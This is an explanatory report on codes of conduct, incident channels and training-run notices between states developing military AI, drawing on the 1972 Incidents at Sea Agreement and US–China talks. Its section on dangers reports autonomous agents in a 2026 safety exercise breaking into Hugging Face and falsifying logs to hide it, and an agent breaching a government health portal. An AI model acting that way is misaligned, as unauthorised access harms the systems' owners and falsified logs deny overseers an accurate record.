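# Codes of conduct and notification channels between states developing military AI

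## What rival states tell each other, and why AI raises the question

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither government announced a ceiling on the AI systems it may build.

Codes of conduct and notification channels address a problem that comes with any powerful military technology. Two states compete for the better weapons, and neither will stop while the other goes on. Yet both would lose from a war that neither chose, started by a faulty machine or a misread exercise. Even while they keep building weapons, they can announce tests in advance, report accidents quickly and agree on rules for the places where their forces meet. The United States and the Soviet Union did a good deal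 of this during the Cold War. AI again raises the question of what such states should tell each other, because the two countries that make the most powerful models are strategic rivals and because software can now act for long stretches without anyone directing it.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the new AI dialogue between the United States and China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide. The Straits Times reported the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

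### Three dangers

The easiest danger to document is an AI system doing something its owner did not intend. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

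Those were civilian systems. The fullest account of failures in military ones is *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some failures are malfunctions. A machine-learning system learns from examples, and there are hardly any examples of the events that matter most to an armed force, such as the start of a nuclear attack. A system that does well in the laboratory may therefore fail badly in conditions unlike its training.

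Autonomous systems can also fail without malfunctioning. A naval officer can follow guidance like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can even disregard an order that no longer makes sense. An autonomous vessel acts on what its designers built into it, and they cannot foresee every encounter. It may also be out of radio contact, so nobody can recall it if the political situation changes. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that their negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

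CNAS also held that even the most advanced AI could not understand such broad guidance. That was fair in 2021, but current models follow loosely worded instructions well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were, if anything, too resourceful. The greater worry now is that a capable system will understand what a commander means and do something else anyway.

A rival may mistake an accident for an attack. If an autonomous patrol boat fires on a foreign ship, the government that owns the ship has to work out whether the other side's leaders ordered it, a local commander did, or nobody did. Governments have always had some doubt about how closely a rival's forces follow orders from the capital, but autonomy adds the possibility that no human intended the act. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA an example that involves no weapons, in which an accidental AI-driven cyberattack shuts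 down a hospital. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The hospital's government cannot tell which of these has happened, though officials on the side responsible may be able to tell easily enough. Australia, as an American ally, had more reason to accept an innocent explanation for the breach of its health portal than a Chinese ministry would have in the same position.

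In *AI and International Security*, Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research describes how weak robustness leads to a malfunction, which opens a path to miscalculation and escalation between states. Puscas treats the technical fault and the political misreading as separate risks that reinforce each other. The outcome is usually called inadvertent escalation, meaning a conflict that starts or grows although neither leadership intended it. The term has a narrower meaning in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group. There it covers only cases where leaders or operators make a situation worse by using AI badly. The proceedings use "unintentional conflict" for cases where nobody can predict an algorithm's behaviour well enough for states to signal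 clearly to each other.

Speed makes the misreading worse. Chinese scholars write about a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans about "hyperwar", and both mean fighting that moves too fast for people to control. A government willing to call its rival before shooting back might not have the few minutes it needs to do so.

The last danger is that, long before any encounter, a state that fears falling behind may shorten its testing. CNAS describes a cycle in which each side expects the other to field a system early and cuts its own tests to keep up, which confirms the other's expectation. The result is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which can happen even if neither side spends much more than before. The evidence is thinner than for the other dangers. It consists of precedents, such as the hurried introduction of poison gas in the First World War and Germany's diversion of money from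 proven weapons to immature jet engines and ballistic missiles in the Second, and civilian cases such as self-driving cars. None of these shows a military AI programme skipping tests because of a rival, and armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that work. Still, the pressure is easy to find outside the military. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slowing AI development for safety and also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

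A telephone line does little to stop states from shortening the testing of their AI systems. If any communication can help, it is a peacetime message that tells a rival how a state tests its systems and gives the rival some reason to believe that the state is not cutting those tests short.

### Kinds of arrangement

A *capability limit* is an agreed ceiling or ban on what a state may develop, build, hold or field. A *confidence-building measure* reduces the risk of unintended conflict through information, contact, observation or agreed behaviour, without limiting capabilities. One such measure is a *code of conduct*, a set of agreed rules, usually without legal force, on how states use their systems or how the systems behave. Another is a *notice*, a message that tells another state about a planned activity or an event, in an agreed form and within an agreed time. A *trigger* is the condition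 that requires a state to send a notice. States send notices and questions through a *channel*, a standing link with named staff and procedures.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If an American agent got into a Chinese network, Washington would have to notify Beijing, and the officials on duty at each end would be the channel. A rule that agents must never touch hospital networks would belong in a code of conduct, while a ban on building agents that can break into networks at all would be a capability limit.

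A notice about AI might concern a training run, a trial or an incident. A *training run* is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. A *trial* is a test of an AI system, in the field or in simulation, before or during service. An *AI incident* is an event in which a system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. The state that receives the notice will want *verification*, a way to check whether the sender's declarations are true and complete.

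States took such steps for centuries before the term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy in 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. According to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the Act asked them to exchange information about major military activities, notify each other in advance and invite observers, all voluntarily. Much of the appeal of these measures is that they are voluntary. Shoker and colleagues point out that governments reluctant to stake their credibility on a treaty may accept a looser measure, and that states can modify such measures more easily than treaties. The drawback is that states can also discard them more easily.

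CNAS divides these measures into four classes, a scheme it takes from Marie-France Desjardins, who wrote about the theory behind them in the 1990s. Each class has an example from the Cold War.

- *Information and communication.* In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders.
- *Inspection and observation.* Under the Helsinki Final Act, states invited foreign observers to watch large exercises that a neighbour might otherwise have taken for preparations to invade.
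- *Rules of the road.* The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restrained American and Soviet ships from dangerous manoeuvres and harassment.
- *Limits on readiness and operations.* The Stockholm Document of 1986 allowed exercises of more than 75,000 troops only where the state had announced them more than a year ahead.

The Stockholm rule fits awkwardly among measures that supposedly limit nothing. It did not reduce anyone's troops or tanks, but it restricted how armies could use them. This may be why some lists of measures have no category for such rules. Shoker and colleagues follow the United Nations in sorting measures into communication, observation, cooperation and transparency, with no category for limits on operations. CNAS does propose such limits for AI, including zones that states would close to autonomous systems. Inspection is harder to apply to AI, because an observer can count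 troops in a field but cannot tell how a vehicle is programmed by looking at it.

### Where communicating ends and limiting begins

The distinction between communicating and limiting is hard to apply, because a duty to report can itself limit what a state does. Suppose two states agree to report every training run above a certain size. Each may still train whatever it wants as long as it reports the run, but a state that keeps its word can no longer do such work in secret, and some military programmes depend heavily on secrecy. A tool for breaking into a rival's networks, for example, loses much of its value once the rival knows to look for it.

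Under the definitions above, this duty still counts as communication, because it doesn't forbid a state from building anything and only adds a burden to building some systems. The Stockholm rule likewise allowed very large exercises as long as they were announced in advance. The size of the burden depends on what the notice must contain. A rival learns little from a bare statement that a large training run has begun, but may learn nearly everything from a description of what the model is for. CNAS describes a middle course that the United States already follows for the legal review of new weapons, which is to urge every state to hold such reviews while sharing none of its own. A duty to notify seems to remain communication as long as a state can comply without disclosing whatever makes the system useful. If it can't, the duty works as a ban, even if the agreement calls it notification.

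Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to enter agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities, and are even less likely to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same.

A rule that a human must approve certain acts is a harder case. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" on AI the same day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the understanding about human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

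For most weapons, a rule requiring human approval before an attack mainly restricts use rather than possession, so it belongs in a code of conduct. A state may still build a hundred autonomous patrol boats and keep them in harbour, as long as an officer must approve any attack. But the same rule would effectively ban a "dead hand", a system that would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an enemy had wiped out the national leadership. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic version called Perimeter. A dead hand is meant to act when no human with authority is left, so requiring a human to approve the launch would defeat its purpose.

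CNAS has this difficulty with its own categories. It separates confidence-building measures from arms control, which it defines as agreements to forgo developing, fielding or employing certain weapons. Yet its list of confidence-building measures includes human control over every nuclear launch, and the drawback it gives is that states would lose any "dead hand" system for automatic retaliation. The list also includes a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, which is clearly a capability limit.

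Ordinary weapons raise a milder version of the problem. If an officer takes thirty seconds to give approval and the enemy's machine decides in one, the rule requiring that approval leaves the state with the same equipment but somewhat less fighting power. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines decided faster, even when they decided badly. A government with that question in mind will not agree that human approval is irrelevant to competition. It may still accept the rule because it would rather keep its own machines under control, whatever the other side does.

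### The case for communication alone

Rival states settle for communication, even if limits would do more, partly because neither Beijing nor Washington is offering limits. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, The Straits Times noted, and Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of that month's summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported.

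In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, some states have insisted that confidence-building measures must not become a substitute for a binding treaty. Pakistan argued that the measures are meaningful in the context of binding rules, which they complement but do not replace. Türkiye wanted to give the measures priority and proceed step by step. Puscas observes that governments' statements about the measures generally follow their existing positions on a treaty.

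The case for communication alone does not depend on whether talking works better than limits, so a supporter of a treaty could accept every step of it. It has six premises.

1. Some of the danger from military AI comes from error and not from intent. Information can correct an error, whereas it does nothing to change a hostile plan.
2. Rivals want to avoid that danger even while they compete. In CNAS's account of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow both recognised that war might come, and both wanted any war to be the result of a deliberate decision.
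3. The state that receives a notice can believe it, or check it well enough. It does not need proof. A government that hears "this was an accident" needs sufficient reason to wait before it responds.
4. A notice gives away less than it saves. Any notice discloses something about the sender's systems, often a weakness, and the premise is that this loss is smaller than the expected cost of the misunderstanding it prevents.
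5. Communication does not embolden the other side or speed up the race. A state might take greater risks if it expected a telephone call to smooth over the consequences, and news of one large training run might prompt a rival to start a larger one. The premise is that such effects are absent or too small to cancel the benefit.
6. The arrangement can last without limits. Officials keep sending notices and answering questions through crises and changes of government, although nothing restrains the competition going on around them.

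If all six hold, rival states can reduce the risk of an unintended conflict over military AI by communicating, without having to give up any capabilities.

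## Codes of conduct for military AI

The best evidence on whether rules of behaviour help rivals that have not agreed to limit their weapons comes from the US and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their warships shadowed and bumped each other and rehearsed attacks, while their pilots flew low over the other side's decks. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing everyone on board the bomber. On 25 May 1972 US Navy Secretary John Warner and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow.

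### What the two navies agreed

Most of the rules amounted to good seamanship. Pedrozo (2012) goes through them article by article in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships operating close together had to stay far enough apart to avoid risk of collision, and a ship sent to watch another could not endanger it. Captains had to keep clear of formations and of carriers launching aircraft. Both navies agreed not to simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on the other's bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Ships in sight of each other had to use international signals, so an American officer who knew no Russian could still tell what a Soviet destroyer was about to do.

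According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides exchanged information about incidents through the naval attachés in their capitals, and officers from both navies met once a year to review the agreement. Neither side gave up any ships or weapons. In this report's terms, the agreement was a code of conduct with a notification channel, but unlike most codes it was legally binding.

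The United States insisted that the treaty have no rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. This was probably because submarines are useful only while hidden, and signaling would reveal their location.

The two governments also never agreed on how close their ships and aircraft could come to each other. Moscow wanted fixed distances, while Washington wanted general rules of conduct. The Soviets gave way on the promise that they could raise the matter again. Richard Moss, a historian who recounted the negotiations for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, thought fixed distances might now be worth having. Radar and GPS make them easy to measure, and a captain has very little time to judge whether a low-flying jet means to attack. In February 2017, a Russian Su-24 passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter at more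 than 500 knots. Two governments can argue for years about whether that breached a general duty of caution, but with a 500-yard limit they could argue only about the radar track.

The yearly review seems to have done much to sustain the rules. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the Americans came close to postponing the May 1980 meeting. Soviet tanks had entered Afghanistan a few months earlier. In April the US Navy complained of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and then of two more. The navy's most senior officer considered a postponement, but a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress for violations, and that a delay might let Moscow claim that the whole agreement needed renegotiating. The delegation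 went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that the Americans raised any pattern of Soviet harassment at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets also complained about how American aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers near exercises, and the Americans changed their procedures.

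### How much credit the agreement deserves

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes these figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain what counted as an incident. Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. His statement is consistent with this decline, but he was not a neutral judge of his own navy's agreement.

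Even if the count is right, other changes in those two years would probably have caused some of the fall anyway. Moss traces the earlier incidents partly to the Soviet naval build-up and partly to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, and relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good at the time.

During the Yom Kippur War in autumn 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. This is harder to attribute to the general mood than to the agreement itself. Lehman's account of specific practices that stopped after specific complaints also suggests that the agreement had an effect. It seems fair to credit it with a real part of the decline, though how large a part is unknown.

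The agreement did not end the incidents altogether. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of uncrewed ships and aircraft in the Indo-Pacific, counts this as a violation. The case is less clear, because the agreement covered conduct on the high seas and the Americans were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters, which the two governments had not agreed on.

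### The United States and China

That second disagreement has hindered every attempt to do the same with China. In 1998 the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up meetings about safety at sea. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Officials discussed the collision under the agreement that September and again in December. The United States maintained that its flights were lawful, while China called them a threat to its security. They could make little progress on safe distances because China considered no distance safe within its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast.

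The US and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014 and added rules for aircraft the following year. Pacific navies, including the US and Chinese navies, adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Marine Link said the code applied regardless of territorial claims. Yet in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the USS Decatur, according to the US Navy. In October 2023 the US Defense Department said it had counted more than 180 risky or coercive Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before.

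These counts are American, and nobody has published a matching count of safe encounters. The rules might have made each encounter safer while the number of encounters grew. Still, the counts show no fall like the one that followed the 1972 agreement.

The Diplomat's *Russian Jet Buzzes US Surveillance Plane Over Black Sea* (2018) argues that China keeps making close intercepts because it gains too much from them, and risks too little, to stop. The Soviet Union had ships all over the world that Americans could harass in return. China meets American forces mostly near its own coast, so it has had less to fear from retaliation. China also appears to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, according to CNAS's 2024 study, whereas in 1980 the Americans decided that a bad year was a reason to hold the meeting.

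Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, opposed copying the 1972 agreement for China. One of his arguments, that China's navy was too weak to deserve equal treatment, is less convincing now because China had no aircraft carrier in service then and has three today. A better argument was that most of the interference between 2005 and 2009 came from China's maritime and fisheries agencies, which a code between navies would not have bound. In March 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of it.

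### A code for autonomous systems

In their 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they encounter foreign forces. They would also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult about incidents, perhaps by hotline while they were happening. Horowitz and Scharre don't insist that the agreement be legally binding, but they want it in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

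Their other, much older model is maritime prize law, which developed from the twelfth century onwards to govern how ships treated each other in wartime. It covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and what a captor owed to a captured crew. Governments needed these rules because captains at sea could not ask for orders, so privateers were, from a government's point of view, autonomous systems.

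The proposal's main attraction is that outsiders can observe conduct. Anyone with a radar can tell whether a patrol boat kept its distance. No navy will let a rival read the boat's code, and the rival might not learn much from it anyway. CNAS's 2024 study distinguishes what a rival can check about an uncrewed system from what it mostly can't.

| A rival can often check | A rival mostly cannot check |
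|---|---|
| Position, speed and course | Whether a person or a program is steering |
| Visible weapons, on some systems | Orders for opening fire in an emergency |
| Everyday behaviour towards other craft | How the owner will react if it loses the system |
| Lights and markings | Which state, or which contractor, operates it |
| Radio and digital broadcasts | How many are in the area, and whether any carries a nuclear weapon |

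A workable agreement would cover only the items in the left-hand column. But most of what a government wants to know in a crisis, including whether an action was intentional, is in the right-hand column.

A rival can also predict less from a machine's past behaviour than from a crew's, because a software update can change overnight how a whole fleet of boats behaves, while a navy's habits change slowly. A hundred correct encounters are good evidence about the next one only if the software is the same and the situation is reasonably similar.

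### Two boats at a reef

Suppose two states claim the same reef, and each sends an armed uncrewed boat to patrol it. One boat, Heron, is programmed to shadow any foreign vessel at 300 metres. The other, Tern, is programmed to treat anything that stays within 500 metres as a threat and to fire a warning burst. Heron responds to gunfire by shooting back.

Two autonomous boats from different states, Heron and Tern, meet at night. Heron closes to 300 metres, Tern fires across its bow, and Heron sinks Tern. Both boats worked as designed, and nobody in either capital made any of these decisions. Heron's government has a genuine recording of Tern firing first, and Tern's government has an equally genuine one of Heron closing in unprovoked. Each government now has to work out what the other intended.

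Now give the two states four rules:

- Each tells the other a day ahead that an armed uncrewed boat will be near the reef.
- Uncrewed boats stay at least 1,000 metres apart.
- No boat fires unless another fires on it.
- A boat that has stopped obeying its operators shows an agreed signal.

Heron's designers have to build in the 1,000-metre limit, so the dangerous meeting happens only if something breaks. If Heron comes in to 300 metres, both sides can see that it is 700 metres inside the limit. Tern holds its fire, and its duty officer calls Heron's. They only have to discuss one boat in the wrong place, not who owns the reef or what anyone intends. Heron's operators can recall it or admit that they can't.

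The distances are invented, but a real agreement would need specific distances like these. Two crews can usually work out what "well clear" means as they approach each other, but two machines could each use a reasonable definition and still differ by 500 metres. The Soviet case for fixed distances is therefore stronger for uncrewed boats than it was for destroyers. The signal for a boat that is out of its operators' control also has a precedent, since a ship that cannot manoeuvre already shows two red lights at night. CNAS's 2024 study recommends creating a way to signal loss of control over uncrewed systems.

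### When breaking the rule pays

The rule against firing first would be the hardest of the four to keep. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could adopt it alone by declaring that its autonomous ships will fire back if attacked. If every state did this and none of their machines fired first, the result could be stable. But CNAS pointed out in a 2024 study that naval battles in the missile age tend to go to whoever attacks effectively first. A government that expected war within the hour would want its boats to shoot first, and its rival could not detect that order until the boats fired.

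A much better established rule broke down for the same reason when submarines came into use. Prize law required an attacker to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. A submarine could do that only by surfacing, which made it easy to sink and gave up the concealment that made it useful. Governments tried to regulate submarines in the early twentieth century but did not adapt the rules to them, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed in the First World War.

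Horowitz and Scharre favor rules that states would hurt their own interests by breaking. The ban on refusing quarter is one, because enemy soldiers who expect to die if they surrender will fight to the end. Keeping a distance in peacetime seems similar, since a state that crowds its rival's vessels can expect the rival to crowd its own. Some rules hold even after fighting starts. Indian and Chinese troops killed each other in the Himalayas in 2020, but they fought mostly with fists and clubs, which Horowitz and Scharre link to agreements from 1996 and 2005.

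Removing the crew weakens the incentive, though. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and then hit an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The two navies had held their yearly review of the 1972 agreement as recently as May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The agreement was of little help because its definition of aircraft covers only manned ones. Even a definition that included drones might not have saved the MQ-9, because a pilot who would not risk killing an American crew may be willing to destroy a machine.

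Predictable behaviour prevents accidents, but it also shows an opponent exactly how far it can push. If Tern always keeps 1,000 metres away from other vessels, any vessel can drive it off the reef by steering at it, including a fishing boat whose owner is not party to any agreement. A rival may also provoke an uncrewed system to record how it reacts, which CNAS's 2024 study calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". Tern's designers will be tempted to add exceptions to its rules, but each exception makes the boat less predictable.

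The fishing boat again raises Pedrozo's problem of civilian proxies, and the United States uses such proxies too. In the Persian Gulf, the US Navy has used uncrewed Saildrone vessels that a contractor operates. A code for autonomous systems would have to cover any vessel that works for a government, whoever owns it. Otherwise, states would give contractors the jobs that the code restricts.

### Marking

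A state might reduce the confusion by marking its autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, but in that case the other pilot can see the missiles. An observer who sees a light that means "no human is controlling this boat" has to take the state's word for it.

States would have reasons to lie about whether a vessel is autonomous. A government could label a remotely controlled boat as autonomous and blame the software for a deliberate ramming. It could also label an autonomous boat as remotely controlled to deter a rival from interfering with it. Horowitz and Scharre accept that marks work only where states have strong reasons to be truthful. They add that "levels of autonomy" are unclear even to the people in charge, and that operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding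 their own systems. A foreign captain would understand those systems even less, and a mark that the captain trusts but misreads could be more dangerous than no mark.

It might be better to mark something that others can test. If a vessel broadcasts that it will not come within 1,000 metres of another ship, that ship's crew will know by the end of the encounter whether this was true, and a state that broadcasts it falsely will soon lose credibility. For the same reason, the loss-of-control signal is more useful than a general label for autonomy. A captain who receives it knows to keep away and call the operators. A state could abuse the signal once or twice, but others would soon stop believing it if the state's boats always reported a loss of control when that was convenient.

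### A modest version

CNAS's 2024 study proposes that the United States and its allies first declare rules for their own uncrewed systems. The United States would then seek small amendments to its existing arrangements with China, and only later a fuller agreement. That agreement would provide radio frequencies for crewed ships and aircraft to contact uncrewed ones where feasible. Both sides would avoid blinding each other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors and would not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from everything except the nuclear rule at any time.

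According to the study, states will probably set such rules aside in a serious crisis whatever they have signed, partly because losing a drone is a less dangerous way to show resolve than losing a ship. The exemption at least requires a state to announce that it is setting the rules aside, which warns its rival. The rules would be most useful in ordinary times, when they might stop a crisis from starting.

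### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The commitments governments have signed on military AI are broad. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is not legally binding, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states undertake to test military AI throughout its life, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators properly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the text it opened for endorsement in November 2023.

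A state would breach the declaration if it fielded a poorly tested targeting system or a patrol boat that nobody could switch off. The state's own testers and auditors could detect the breach. A rival would probably learn of it only when the system failed, and even then could not easily tell careless testing from bad luck. The declaration has more effect inside a government than between governments. As Horowitz and Scharre say of such principles generally, an official who wants more testing can cite the document when arguing with colleagues.

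Fewer major powers have endorsed each successive text from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at The Hague in 2023. About sixty states backed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China. At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed, but neither the United States nor China did. The texts had become more specific, which may explain part of the decline, though the United States had also changed governments.

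The A Coruña principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Breaches of these are as hard to see from outside as breaches of the Political Declaration. The signatories also encourage each other to share information about national oversight, and other states can at least see who has published something. But this applies only where sharing is consistent with national security, so a state that publishes nothing can cite national security as the reason.

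Horowitz and Scharre warned that governments might treat a broad code as a substitute for specific rules, or quarrel over its wording and set up rival forums, as happened with codes for cyberspace. A state that held back because it trusted the code would also be vulnerable if others cheated. This risk is small for these texts, because hardly anything in them would make a state hold back.

### Human control, in 2024 and 2026

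In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. A system that can launch without a person deciding to would clearly breach the agreement, but it would be nearly impossible to see from outside. Intelligence agencies might find such a system, but if they didn't, the first evidence of it would be a launch.

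Horowitz and Scharre expect that most states would sign a pledge that humans will make launch decisions only if it already matched their practice, so a rival's cheating would do them little harm. A more serious gap is that the pledge doesn't cover the information behind those decisions. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president believes it and orders a launch, a human has still made the decision, and nobody has broken the agreement.

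The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is far broader and vaguer. Bessent ruled out major operations without a human and said in the same interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, The Straits Times reported. A missile-defence system that fires at an incoming missile on its own would breach the second, wider wording, but almost certainly not the first.

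When asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. A week later, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). So it is unclear whether Beijing thinks it has agreed to what Bessent described.

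Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation at once. If one approval is enough, an officer could release a thousand drones in the morning to choose their own targets until evening, and the state would still comply with the agreement. If each strike needs approval, every strike in that operation would violate it. The drones would look the same to the people under attack in either case, so only the attacker's own officers and records could show who approved what.

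The understanding could also undermine the incident channel that the same two leaders agreed to in September. The channel works best if a government whose machine has fired without orders says so at once. But in doing so, the government would now be admitting that a machine used force with no human involved, and the worse the incident, the closer it would come to confessing that it had broken its word. Officials might prefer to say nothing or pretend that someone gave the order. The two governments could remove most of this problem by agreeing not to treat a promptly reported malfunction as a breach, but neither has announced such an agreement.

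## Giving notice of training

Rules of behaviour apply to systems already in service, whereas a state would give notice of training before the model exists, when a rival could observe only a data centre drawing a lot of power.

A notice of training can give the size of the run, its dates and place, the model's purpose and the planned safety tests. For example, one defence ministry might tell another that it will train a model to pick out ships in satellite images, using about 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) at a named data centre from 1 to 31 March. It might add that it will test how often the model mistakes fishing boats for warships in bad weather before any unit uses it. A shorter notice might give only the size and dates.

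### Who has proposed it

Most proposals for reporting training runs come from people who also want to limit those runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose members would report any run above a "Monitored Threshold" to an international technical body before starting it. Inspectors would have to approve the run, and the body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. The treaty would ban runs above a second, higher threshold.

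*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would require an authority to approve training in advance, and five would require reports on the use of computing power. The paper covers only proposals with detailed enforcement measures, so it would have left out a scheme that required only notice of training.

People who want states to communicate without agreeing to limits mostly ask for notice of something other than training. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes shared definitions, routine exchanges about risks and domestic rules, procedures for notifying incidents, and reviews afterwards. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* comes a little closer to training. It recommends that technical experts from the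 two governments regularly share plans and research on assessing the risks of models, without bargaining over concessions. Red lines might come later, once there is some trust.

Few people seem to advocate advance notice of training runs without a permission requirement or a ceiling. This is not very surprising, because many of the secrets that states and companies keep concern training, whereas foreigners may already know about an accident that crossed a border. A state that reports a run under a treaty with a ceiling also gets permission to proceed, but under notice alone it gets only its rival's notices, which are of little use if the rival has less to report or is less honest.

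### What governments hear from their own developers

A government can give notice of a training run only if it knows about the run, so each state would first need a domestic system for reporting training. Paul Triolo made the same point about serious incidents, telling VOA that the United States and China would both need domestic reporting systems before they could notify each other.

The United States had such a system for a little over a year. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of ongoing or planned work on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Before that, officials typically learned of a new model when its developer announced it, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the location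 and computing power of each cluster. As of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above the main threshold. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

No comprehensive federal law on AI has replaced it, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). In June 2026 Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models after training but before release. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

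The European Union's AI Act sets a clearer duty to report training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. South Korea's AI law and China's TC260 framework both single out systems trained with close to 10^26 operations, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva. The Chinese framework is only guidance.

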